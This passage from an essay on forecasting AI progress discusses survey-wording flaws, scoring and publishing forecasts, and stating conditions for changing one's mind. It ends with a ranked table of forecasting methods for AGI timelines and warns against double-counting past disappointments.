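Few people will work hard on a forecast for a reward paid in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried asking its panellists what share of the panel will later choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. It first reported the average answer for the fastest scenario, 23 percent, as if it were the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected because someone who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance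 that everyone will. The institute corrected the wording.

The same critic mentions an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered the public's estimate of extinction risk 750,000-fold. People put the risk at 5 percent when they answered in percentages, but at about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Scoring can't show that one of these estimates is badly wrong until the deadline has passed, so for distant events the wording needs as much care as the scoring.

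The scored questions also have to be about AI, because a good overall record can hide a consistent error on that subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, even though superforecasters did worse than experts at forecasting AI benchmarks.

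Publishing forecasts has already helped forecasters notice their errors. The *AI 2027* team says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that recording its 2025 forecasts in advance was useful, and it invites others to do the same for 2026. No experiment has tested whether AI forecasters who publish and score their predictions become more accurate than those who do not.

Forecasters can also write down what would change their minds. Suppose someone sees a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2035, and a 50 percent chance that AI will reach a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027. If reaching that horizon would raise their AGI estimate to 45 percent, missing it must lower the estimate to 15, because the two must average 30. Someone who would go up to 45 but never below 30 has made a mistake they can find without waiting for the result. The same calculation applies to sceptics who plan to lower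 their estimate after every disappointment but not to raise it after a success.

This check exposes inconsistent beliefs, but beliefs can be consistent and still wrong. The closest experimental support comes from the tests of "considering the opposite". The adversarial collaboration shows that people can write down such conditions, but nobody has yet tested whether doing so makes their forecasts of when AGI will arrive more accurate.

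### Which methods have the best support?

The ranking below is a judgement of how strong the evidence is that each method would improve an AI timeline. It gives more weight to tests against real outcomes and tests on AI itself.

| Rank and method | Best evidence | Could it make dates too late? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training and averaging | Scored tournaments, on questions lasting months | Yes, if people learn to expect too little change or share a cautious bias |
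| 2. Extending measured trends | Scored AI benchmarks, a few years ahead | Yes, if progress has sped up |
| 3. Reference classes | Completed construction projects | Yes, if the class consists of delayed projects |
| 4. Publishing and scoring forecasts | Errors that forecasters found in their own records | Little risk, unless scorers give credit only for caution |
| 5. Asking in several ways | A randomised survey showing large effects, but not which answer is better | Yes, if the forecaster keeps only the later date |
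| 6. Saying in advance what would change one's mind | Logic, and experiments on related methods | Little risk if the conditions cover both directions |
| 7. Counting failed years | No test against outcomes for AGI | Yes, if the early years say little about current methods |
| 8. Debating opponents | One small study, in which people barely moved | Yes, if the opponents are too sceptical |

The order would change for a different purpose. Asking the same question in several ways shows most quickly how uncertain a forecaster is, and counting failed years helps someone who has no starting estimate. For a forecast of next year's test scores, a recent trend is probably a better starting point than a panel's average opinion.

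Forecasters who combine these methods can also correct for the same thing more than once. Someone might choose a low starting probability because AI has disappointed people before, add ten years because large projects run late, and use a slow long-run trend because earlier surges faded. Each choice may be reasonable alone, but all three draw on past disappointments, and together they could make the forecast date for AGI decades too late.
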